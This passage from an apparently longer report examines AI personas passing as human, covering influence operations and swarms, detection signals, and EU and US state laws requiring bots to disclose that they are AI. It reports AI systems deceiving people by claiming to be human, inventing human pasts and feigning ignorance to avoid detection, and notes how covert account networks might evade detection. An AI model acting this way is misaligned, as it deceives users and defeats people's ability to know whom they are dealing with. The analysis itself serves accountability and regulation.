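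Readers rarely question a commenter, and they may get no answer if they do. The 1,532 released comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 could have come from an account returning to a discussion or a second account joining it. The members were therefore in much the same position as the students who read finished Turing test transcripts and did worse than the people who had asked the questions. They had one comment to go on, with a median length of 226 words. That is longer than a typical chat message, but the model had chosen what every sentence was about.

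Claims of experience are also almost impossible to check. A reader can look up a credential or ask a self-described doctor for a diagnosis, but assault survivors share no particular facts that an impostor would get wrong. Few readers would ask a survivor for proof, and most would think badly of anyone who did. The Zurich accounts relied on experience about 17 times as often as on credentials. Whatever the reason, this left readers with very little to test.

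An obvious mistake may not matter much either. Around November 2025, an Instagram account began posting pictures of "Jessica Foster", a supposed US soldier, including some of her beside President Trump and in heels on a warship. It gained more than a million followers in four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Daily Beast noticed that her Super Bowl picture showed the Kansas City Chiefs, who had missed the playoffs that season. Millions of Americans would know that. NDTV nevertheless reports that many followers did not know she wasn't real. Others may have known and not cared, since people follow an account like this for the pictures, and nobody had asked them to judge whether she was real.

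### From single personas to swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI-controlled agents that could reach far more people than one convincing persona. They define a *swarm* as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they go, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

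Most of the paper's account of swarms is a forecast. One operator might run thousands of personas that settle into different communities and seem to reach the same opinion independently. People who are guided by what others appear to think would then overestimate that opinion's popularity. The personas might also harass a politician or journalist until the target withdrew from public life. Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways conditional and expect the outcome to depend on how platforms rank posts and make money.

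The operations that investigators have observed are more modest. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports on one that was active before the American midterm elections. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another, in which accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators had ChatGPT write code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms, which is a step towards a swarm. But they also had it polish their work reports, which indicates that the operation still had human staff. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched".

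The Zurich experiment used 33 accounts, but a researcher read every comment and the accounts hardly ever appeared in the same thread. They were therefore not a swarm, and were unlikely to give anyone a false impression of agreement. The experiment is evidence that a single AI-written reply can persuade someone who has asked to hear the other side.

Reaching people does not always change their minds. During the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but argue that AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. That is plausible, but the evidence for persuasion comes mostly from experiments, and nobody has yet shown a swarm shifting a real political debate.

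### What can give a network away

Thirty-three accounts can have something odd in common even if each looks normal, as the filter in the Zurich experiment shows. Many people go for months without discussing recent news, so one account that does so is unremarkable. But it would be very strange if 33 accounts replied to a total of some 1,500 posts over four months and none of those posts depended on anything from the past year. This knowledge signal appears only in the group, as with the crowd of personas who all knew the melting point of aluminium. Jaidka and Ahmed did not look for it.

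Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments differed from human replies in earlier studies of the same forum. Most of those human replies made no appeal to authority, whereas 74.8% of the AI comments cited an outside source. They also note that 93.3% of the AI comments disagreed with the poster, but this is weaker evidence because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. They did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads, and another operator's models might produce quite different patterns.

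Investigators more often look for behaviour that is too similar to be independent, such as accounts that post the same links at the same times. Here they have to allow for how many accounts they are comparing. Among 10,000 accounts there are

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

pairs. If a coincidence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any one pair of unrelated accounts, about 50 pairs will show it anyway. Real people also act alike for ordinary reasons. Campaigners who have all read the same newsletter may post the same argument within an hour, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that detectors will have trouble telling them from a swarm. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate exactly this kind of campaign.

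Other traces do not depend on what the accounts write. Platform data indicated that the "Hoskins" accounts were active from Iran, although his biography described him as American. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a similar mismatch. The International Burke Institute called itself a community of experts based in Israel, but the ChatGPT accounts that promoted it originated in Russia. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, adds that the campaign used AI-written posts and a fake "sovereignty" index to spread pro-Russian narratives. Only the platform can see where somebody logs in, and only the developer can see what they ask the model to write. The developer has no such record if the operator runs a downloaded model.

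## The European Union's duty to disclose and its exception for obvious AI

Members of the public can't see where an account logs in or which model writes its messages. The European Union's AI Act therefore places the duty to disclose on the suppliers of AI systems, who know what they have built. Under Article 50(1), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, suppliers must design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Under the *obviousness exception*, no notice is necessary if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 50*, gives the risk of "impersonation or deception" as the reason for the duty.

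The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems that were already on the market. Amendments from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave suppliers of existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but no extra time to meet the disclosure duty in Article 50(1). The disclosure duty and its exception keep their original wording in the amended text of 27 July, which appears in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

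### Who has to give notice, and when

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, give the most detailed account of the rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duty falls on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. A company that retrains somebody else's system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, and to systems released under an open licence. A model on its own does not count as a system, and the Commission only encourages its developer to build in disclosure, whereas Gausen and colleagues want disclosure built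 into every model.

The interaction must also be direct. A support worker who drafts replies with an AI tool and sends them herself doesn't trigger Article 50(1). The Iranian operators who had ChatGPT revise their articles would probably fall outside it for the same reason. But a provider can't avoid the duty merely because a human could step in and review the messages. It is unclear whether the duty covers synthetic respondents, because the Commission requires an exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character", and an agent that fills in a web form may never get a reply from anyone.

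The notice must say explicitly that the other party is not human, and must appear no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions does not meet this requirement, nor does calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning that it "uses LLMs". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, health or financial advice, and conversations with children or elderly people.

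Providers must also ensure that the system discloses what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Show your work* (2026), takes this to mean that a machine must answer honestly when asked whether it is one. "Big sis Billie", which carried an AI label but told an elderly man that it was real, would fail this test, although he lived in New Jersey and the rule did not yet apply. The duty to respond to confusion matters for Diep's AI neurosurgeons, because a patient who asks where the surgeon trained has clearly been misled, even without asking whether the surgeon is a machine.

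AI agents that book tables or negotiate contracts may interact with people their provider never anticipated. If the provider can't tell in advance whether this will happen, it must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.

The duty to disclose also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt too. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, so Turing tests can continue. A repeat of the Zurich experiment on Reddit might also qualify, in which case Reddit users would have to rely on research ethics and other laws for protection.

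### What counts as obvious

A provider that relies on the obviousness exception must show that it applies. The Commission takes its benchmark, the *average consumer*, from EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target audience who can easily reach it. It then considers how well informed and attentive an average member of that group would be, allowing for language, culture and familiarity with AI. The expected level is higher for a professional audience and lower for one likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

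The next step is to decide whether that average person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The Commission's list of relevant factors includes writing style, whether a voice sounds robotic, whether a chatbot's profile picture shows a human, and how personalised the conversation can become. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention what the system knows.

The Commission wants the exception read narrowly because it deprives people of a protection. The exception applies only if an average person in the audience would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise them. It cites no experiments for this, but Jones and Bergen's results for frequent chatbot users support the claim.

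If a system is open to the public, including vulnerable people to whom the AI would be less obvious, the provider can't use the exception. This is stricter than a test based on the average user. If nine users in ten recognise the AI immediately but the tenth is a child who doesn't, the provider still has to give notice. A provider could object in court that the Act's test refers only to a reasonably well-informed person, and the court would be free to agree.

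The Commission's examples of obvious AI include:

- a coding assistant available only to professional developers
- an internal assistant for trained employees
- a diagnostic aid for health professionals
- AI in a home appliance that does nothing beyond running the appliance

Most of the examples that don't require notice have a restricted audience. The oven doesn't, but few people of any age would suspect that a person was operating it. The examples that do require notice are a help-desk chatbot whose replies people may take for a human's, a realistic avatar in virtual reality, and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

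The European Commission (2026) had been more lenient in the draft it published for consultation in May:

| Subject | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the exception | No special instruction | Restrictive, with "almost no doubt left" |
| Video-game characters | Exempt | Exempt in single-player games if the AI is obvious to all users |
| Questions about whether it is an AI | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required |
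| Agents that may meet strangers | Must disclose that they are AI | Must also disclose whom they act for |

The change for games makes sense, because a stranger in an online game may well be another player.

### Can a machine's knowledge make it obvious?

A provider might argue that no notice is necessary because a language model's knowledge makes it obvious to reasonable people that they are dealing with AI.

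The first premise, that models reveal themselves, is true of some systems but can be false when a model adopts a persona. Models still sometimes give themselves away, but Westwood's synthetic respondent declined nearly every task meant to expose it, and a model posing as an expert has little knowledge to hide.

The second premise, that reasonable people notice, has even less support. The interrogators in San Diego knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine, yet they seldom tested knowledge and usually took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human. The Reddit members had no such warning, and none is known to have suggested that AI had written the comments.

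If anything, the experiments overestimate how much an average person would notice. The participants were looking for a machine, which people seldom do in ordinary conversation, and they could ask whatever they liked. This counts against a provider's possible objection that undergraduates and paid volunteers are not the "observant and circumspect" people described in the Act.

People can also notice an unusual answer and misinterpret it, as did the judges who took Cynthia Clay for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

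Even if both premises were true, the AI would not necessarily be obvious in the sense the law requires. Notice must be given no later than the first interaction, but an AI's knowledge usually reveals that it is not human only after someone asks the right question. By then, the person may have spent an hour confiding in it.

A knowledge signal also leaves more doubt than the Commission allows. It gives no figure for "almost no doubt", but suppose it means 95% certainty, or odds of 19 to 1. If 5% of the speakers someone meets online are bots, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the evidence would have to multiply them by

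$$\frac{19/1}{1/19} = 361.$$

If one person in a hundred can write a correct Fortran program, even seeing one multiplies the odds that the writer is an AI by only about 97, and hardly any ordinary conversation includes a signal that strong.

### An assistant that hides nothing

The argument is more convincing for an assistant with no human name or invented past. If it competently answers questions about a drug interaction, a tax rule and a bug in a Fortran program, each within seconds, most users would realise that no human is typing. The San Diego experiments don't count against this, because even the plainer prompt told the models to pass as human.

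Even so, the user's certainty probably comes more from the setting than from the answers. Someone who opens an app sold as an AI chatbot knows what it is before asking anything. If the provider put the same model behind a bank's chat window, a customer couldn't tell from a quick, expert answer whether the AI had replied directly or an employee had used an AI tool. The Act requires the provider to give notice if the AI replies directly, but Article 50(1) doesn't apply if an employee reviews and sends the reply.

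The guidelines accept that an assistant can be obviously AI when its audience is narrow. A professional developer who uses a coding assistant has no reason to expect a human, and can easily recognise that the suggestions come from AI. The Commission attributes this to the developer's expertise and the context of use. It does not apply the exception to a help-desk chatbot for the public, however much the chatbot knows. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* describes the Commission's view of the exception as "relatively strict" and discusses general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants in particular.

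A notice usually takes one line at the start of the conversation, while the exception requires the provider to analyse its audience and be ready to defend the result. For most honest providers the notice is the easier choice, even if it may seem excessive for a product that almost nobody mistakes for a person. The notice also protects the few users who would otherwise make that mistake.

### Better imitation, weaker claim

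The better a system imitates the limits of what a person knows, the harder it is for its provider to claim that the AI is obvious. That claim is strongest for a model that answers every question, at least with a specialist audience, and much weaker for one that has learned to dismiss a question about the Peace of Westphalia as a 19-year-old gamer might. Instructions to conceal knowledge also count against the provider, because they are written evidence that it did not want the AI to be obvious.

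A provider can't qualify for the exception by leaving a few mistakes in a chatbot's human persona so that attentive users can work out that it is an AI, because this would still fall short of "almost no doubt". Article 50(1) does allow convincing imitations if they are disclosed. A companion chatbot can claim never to have heard of Fortran, provided that its user knows it is an AI. The notice seriously harms only products that depend on deception, which the rule is meant to prevent.

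Enforcement is harder when an AI imitates a human well. Anyone affected can complain, but a person who never finds out about the deception has no reason to, so a convincing covert persona is likely to attract fewer complaints than a poor one. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles some systems, such as those whose provider also supplies the underlying model. A breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

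Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative. They would do better to examine a system's design and prompts than to ask whether its users had noticed anything. But they first have to find the provider, and someone who runs a downloaded model behind false accounts is unlikely to have given their name.

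## United States laws on bots that could be taken for people

In the United States, the states have written most of the rules on disclosing bots, and they differ on what should trigger the duty to disclose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 state laws on *companion chatbots*. These laws mostly cover bots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship over many conversations. At the beginning of September, the laws of California, New York and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. Maine and Utah have separate laws on bots used in commerce.

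According to Tobey and colleagues, all 12 laws require providers to disclose clearly that users are talking to an AI system, but California's general duty applies only if a reasonable person would be misled.

Suppose a companion persona on a company's app tells users that it grew up in Ohio. When a user asks for help with a derivative, it replies that it never got as far as calculus, though the model could have answered at once. Where the user lives determines whether the company has to disclose that the persona is an AI and whether the feigned ignorance matters.

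### Intent to mislead

California's SB 1001 took effect in July 2019, before language models could hold a convincing conversation. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids using a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The ban applies only if the person using the bot also aims at "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication" in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to "influence a vote in an election".

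If the Ohio persona only keeps people company, SB 1001 does not apply, even if the persona invents a childhood. If it recommends a brand of vitamins and says they cured its bad back, the law probably applies, because the claim is false and the company is using it to make a sale. The case is less clear if everything the persona tells users about the vitamins is true, because the company could argue that it misled them about who was speaking but not about the content.

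An instruction in the persona prompt to hide the model's knowledge of calculus is evidence of intent, because it suggests that the company wanted users to think they were talking to a human. The evidence is not conclusive, since a writer might make a character bad at maths just to give it some personality. The instruction also doesn't show that the company wanted to sell anything.

The company may also not have chosen the lie. Operator claimed to be human without being told to, and a model told only to be a friendly woman called Dana might invent the Ohio childhood itself. Liability under SB 1001 depends on the intent of the person using the bot, so a company that didn't know what its model was telling people has a defence, though a weaker one once users complain.

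The law also defines a bot narrowly. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the definition, an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". A character inside a company's own app may not be an "account". An operator who uses a model to draft posts but approves each one by hand could argue that the posts are the result of a person, as the Zurich researchers on Reddit might have done. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but it stalled in committee that August.

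Anyone who discloses the bot clearly is not liable under SB 1001, whatever they intended.

### What a reasonable person would believe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give a clear notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". The requirement applies regardless of the operator's intent.

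Under this test, imitating the limits of human knowledge can create the duty. The story about Ohio gives a person a direct reason to believe they are talking to a human, and the remark about calculus removes a possible reason to doubt it. It makes no difference whether the company wrote those lines or the model made them up.

California's SB 243 requires notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, whereas Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires it unless it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI. If a reasonable person would be unsure, the European rule therefore requires notice, but SB 243 arguably doesn't.

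The setting can matter more than the persona. A reasonable person who downloads an app advertised as "your AI friend" knows that the Ohio persona is an AI, even if the imitation is perfect. The same persona would mislead almost anyone if it started a conversation on a dating site. The Turing tests in San Diego are therefore useful evidence in such a case but would not settle it, because an app's users usually have information beyond the conversation itself.

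If the company stopped making the bot feign ignorance of calculus, it would probably still have a duty to disclose, because many people can differentiate a polynomial and users could still take the bot for a person. Removing the bot's claim to a childhood in Ohio would be a better change.

SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes customer service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the definition is based on what a system can do, not what its developer built it for, so some general-purpose chatbots probably fall within it.

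Maine's law covers some of what California's leaves out. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing it is human, unless they give notice. "May mislead" seems easier to prove than California's "would be misled". A shop whose sales bot claims to come from Ohio would need to give notice in Maine, while California's SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service. But Maine's law doesn't apply to personas unrelated to commerce.

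### A user's question

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.

"Are you a real person?" would qualify, but "Which part of Ohio?" would not. Neither would "What's the derivative of $x^2$?", even if the customer asks it to find out whether the persona is a machine. A customer in Utah who suspects a bot is therefore better off asking outright than testing it.

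Utah's duty to disclose on request applies whether or not a bot feigns ignorance. But a persona that pretends not to know calculus gives the customer one less reason to ask, so the customer may never trigger the duty. This is the main weakness of Utah's rule, and it also limits disclosure on request as a safeguard in AI models themselves.

Where Utah considers the risk higher, it requires disclosure even if nobody asks. People in licensed or state-certified occupations must disclose the use of AI at the start if it collects sensitive data or gives advice that a client might rely on for an important decision, such as one about health or money. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a separate rule for mental health chatbots requires disclosure before the first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks.

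Under Utah's consumer protection laws, a business cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. A business that discloses its use of AI at the outset and throughout the conversation is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rule.

### Notice in every case

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires anyone who runs an AI companion to notify users that they are not communicating with a human, regardless of what the users believe. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

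Neither the childhood nor the calculus affects this duty for the Ohio persona, and the company would owe the same notice if the persona said it was a machine. But human imitation can still affect whether a product counts as a companion. Washington's definition, for instance, requires "human-like responses" and the ability to sustain a relationship, and an invented childhood makes it harder to deny that a product has either. Tobey and colleagues found broader wording in the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

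An early draft of Washington's law followed California's approach, requiring notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. The final version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), drops that condition. From January 2027, AI companions must give notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour for users known to be minors and on products aimed at minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes this as going a step further than California.

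New York's rule is also simpler, because a court only has to find out whether the notice appeared. California's test may require evidence of how people perceive a persona, which is hard to obtain and changes as models improve. The drawback of New York's rule is that some people receive the notice when they already know they are talking to an AI.

### A ban on claiming to be human

A disclosure notice can fail if the persona contradicts it, as happened with Meta's "Big sis Billie". Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop AI companions "claiming to be human, including when asked", and to prevent "any output that refutes or conflicts with the disclosure". These requirements protect users of any age.

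A chatbot that says "I'm a real woman" plainly breaks the rule, but "I grew up in Ohio" is a harder case. A language model did not grow up anywhere, so the sentence conflicts with the notice if taken literally. But if the law is read that strictly, it would rule out almost every persona with a past, even when the user has asked for a story. Tobey and colleagues read the ban more narrowly, as stopping chatbots from "expressly representing themselves as human", which might allow the claim about Ohio. The words "any output" give the stricter reading some support.

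The same problem arises when an AI feigns ignorance. "I can't help with calculus" is consistent with being an AI, since a developer might have restricted the product. An AI that instead says "I dropped out before we got to calculus" invents a human reason for the same refusal, implying that it is a person who went to school.

An earlier version, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human altogether. The final law requires only "reasonable measures", which is more realistic given how often models with personas fail to disclose that they are AIs, but it leaves open how much is enough. Adding a line to the prompt without testing the result may not be reasonable, since Diep's honesty instruction barely affected some models. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposed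 a defence for operators who disclose that the chatbot is an AI, adopt a protocol against claims to be human and refer suicidal users to help, but the final law does not include one.

Since the September survey, California and New York have both added bans that protect children. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) takes effect in January 2027. The features it bars for minors include outputs suggesting that the companion is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". Because the ban covers fictional characters, the company can't offer the Ohio persona to a 15-year-old, even one who knows it is invented.

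New York also forbids features that deceive minors about the bot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The ban covers anything that tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". No clause mentions a bot pretending to know less than it does, but this can help to deceive a child.

The ban also affects some adults. An operator may offer the prohibited features only after an approved age check shows that the user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses the check gets the children's version.

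Critics object to the law's breadth. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version of the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools. This worry still seems fair, because the final law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, exempting only tools confined to purposes such as customer service or research.

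California's new law is narrower on this point. In GovBuddy's text, *SB 1119* (2026), also called Adam's Law, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". Operators must find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child. The Ohio persona is less likely to break this law than New York's, because California's covers claims rather than everything that suggests a human character.

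The law keeps SB 243's reasonable-person rule for everyone but repeals its separate duty to notify known minors. The repeal takes effect in January 2027 and the replacement in July, so California will apparently have no disclosure rule specific to children for six months.

### Finding the operator and proving a breach

These laws differ in what they require and in who can enforce them. SB 1001 gives individuals no right to sue, although Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* predicts that regulators and private plaintiffs will try to sue under California's unfair competition law. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the AI companion notice requirement, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Washington lets consumers sue under its Consumer Protection Act (Mayer Brown, 2026).

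| Law | Who can bring a case | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured by a breach | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Utah | Division of Consumer Protection | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York, companion notice | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |
| Washington, from 2027 | Individual consumers, among others | Actual damages, court orders, legal costs |
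| New York, ban for minors, from 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Public prosecutors | Up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

(Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf.)

The evidence needed depends on what triggers the duty to disclose. A few screenshots may be enough to show that a notice was missing. In Utah, a transcript can show that a customer asked whether they were talking to a human and what the bot replied. SB 243 may require testimony or experiments on what people would believe. SB 1001 requires proof of someone's state of mind, so the persona prompt and the company's internal messages matter most.

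All this assumes there is a company to sue. Suppose instead that an anonymous campaigner runs the Ohio persona on a social network to win votes in California, which is close to the central case that SB 1001 forbids. A suspicious voter asks the persona to solve an integral. She learns almost nothing if it declines, but a correct and clearly explained answer within a second gives her good reason to report the account.

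She doesn't have proof, since the account may belong to an engineer from Cleveland. Even if she knew that a model wrote the reply, that would be one automated message, and the statute applies only to accounts that are entirely or almost entirely automated. The reply also doesn't show who runs the account or what they want.

SB 1001 also exempts online platforms from its duties. An investigator would have to obtain the platform's login records, find the person behind the account and then look for the prompt. A calculus question can help the investigator decide which accounts to investigate, but it can't identify the operator.

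In recent cases against chatbot companies, state attorneys general have relied on long-standing rules about consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse its chatbot of hurting children and deceiving adults. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* summarises the core allegation as OpenAI marketing its products as safe while rushing its safety testing. The alleged deception therefore concerns safety, not a bot passing for a person. Florida has brought its own suit, and Calvert expects other plaintiffs to use it as a model (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026).

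Also on 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that "present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors". The attorneys general are seeking to protect children and users' private conversations if the business is sold. The filing does not itself penalise those personas, but the case shows that an operator can be known and still be insolvent.

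General consumer law has one advantage over the bot statutes: nobody has to decide whether a product is a "companion" or an "account". A company that tells customers a bot is human in order to sell them something may well be engaging in an ordinary deceptive practice. The newer laws mainly make the duty clearer and allow a case to be brought before anyone has lost money.

### Federal law and free speech

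The Federal Trade Commission can use its general power against deceptive business practices to act on lies told through a bot. When New York's governor signed the ban for minors in late October 2026, LaCasse described the states as acting "in lieu of federal action". Congress could replace the state laws with a single rule, since federal law prevails where the two conflict. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so operators still have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

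A court might do so on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and a compulsory notice makes an operator publish words it would rather leave out. The operator of a political bot could add that readers will dismiss a sound argument as soon as they see the notice.

The usual reply relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a warning that they might still owe costs. Governments can generally require businesses to add plain, uncontroversial facts to their advertising to prevent deception, provided the burden is reasonable. The disclosure "This is an AI" states a very plain fact.

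Courts can reject a disclosure requirement even when the required statement is factual. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centres disclose that they had no licence, partly because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it. States defending bot laws have stronger evidence of need. They can cite experiments in which people repeatedly mistook an AI model for a human, and the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, who died on his way to meet a chatbot.

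SB 1001 requires disclosure that the speaker is a bot, but not the name of whoever runs it. That is a reply to critics who might argue, citing the Court's 1995 decision to strike down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, that people should be as free to campaign anonymously through a bot. The greater danger is to humans wrongly suspected of being bots. If officials or platforms treated a surprising answer about calculus as proof, an anonymous writer might have to reveal their identity to show that they were human. That is a good reason to treat knowledge tests as grounds for further inquiry rather than as proof.

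New York's ban for minors is more open to a First Amendment challenge than any of the notice laws, because it restricts what a character can be, while they only require the operator to add a notice. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot to play a homesick soldier from Ohio is asking for fiction, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that California could not ban the sale of violent video games to minors. New York can argue that it is regulating the design of a product that, unlike a game on a disc, forms attachments with children. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case against Character.AI declined to hold at that early stage that it was. Even so, a court would probably find it easier to uphold a required notice above the soldier's messages than a ban on the character.
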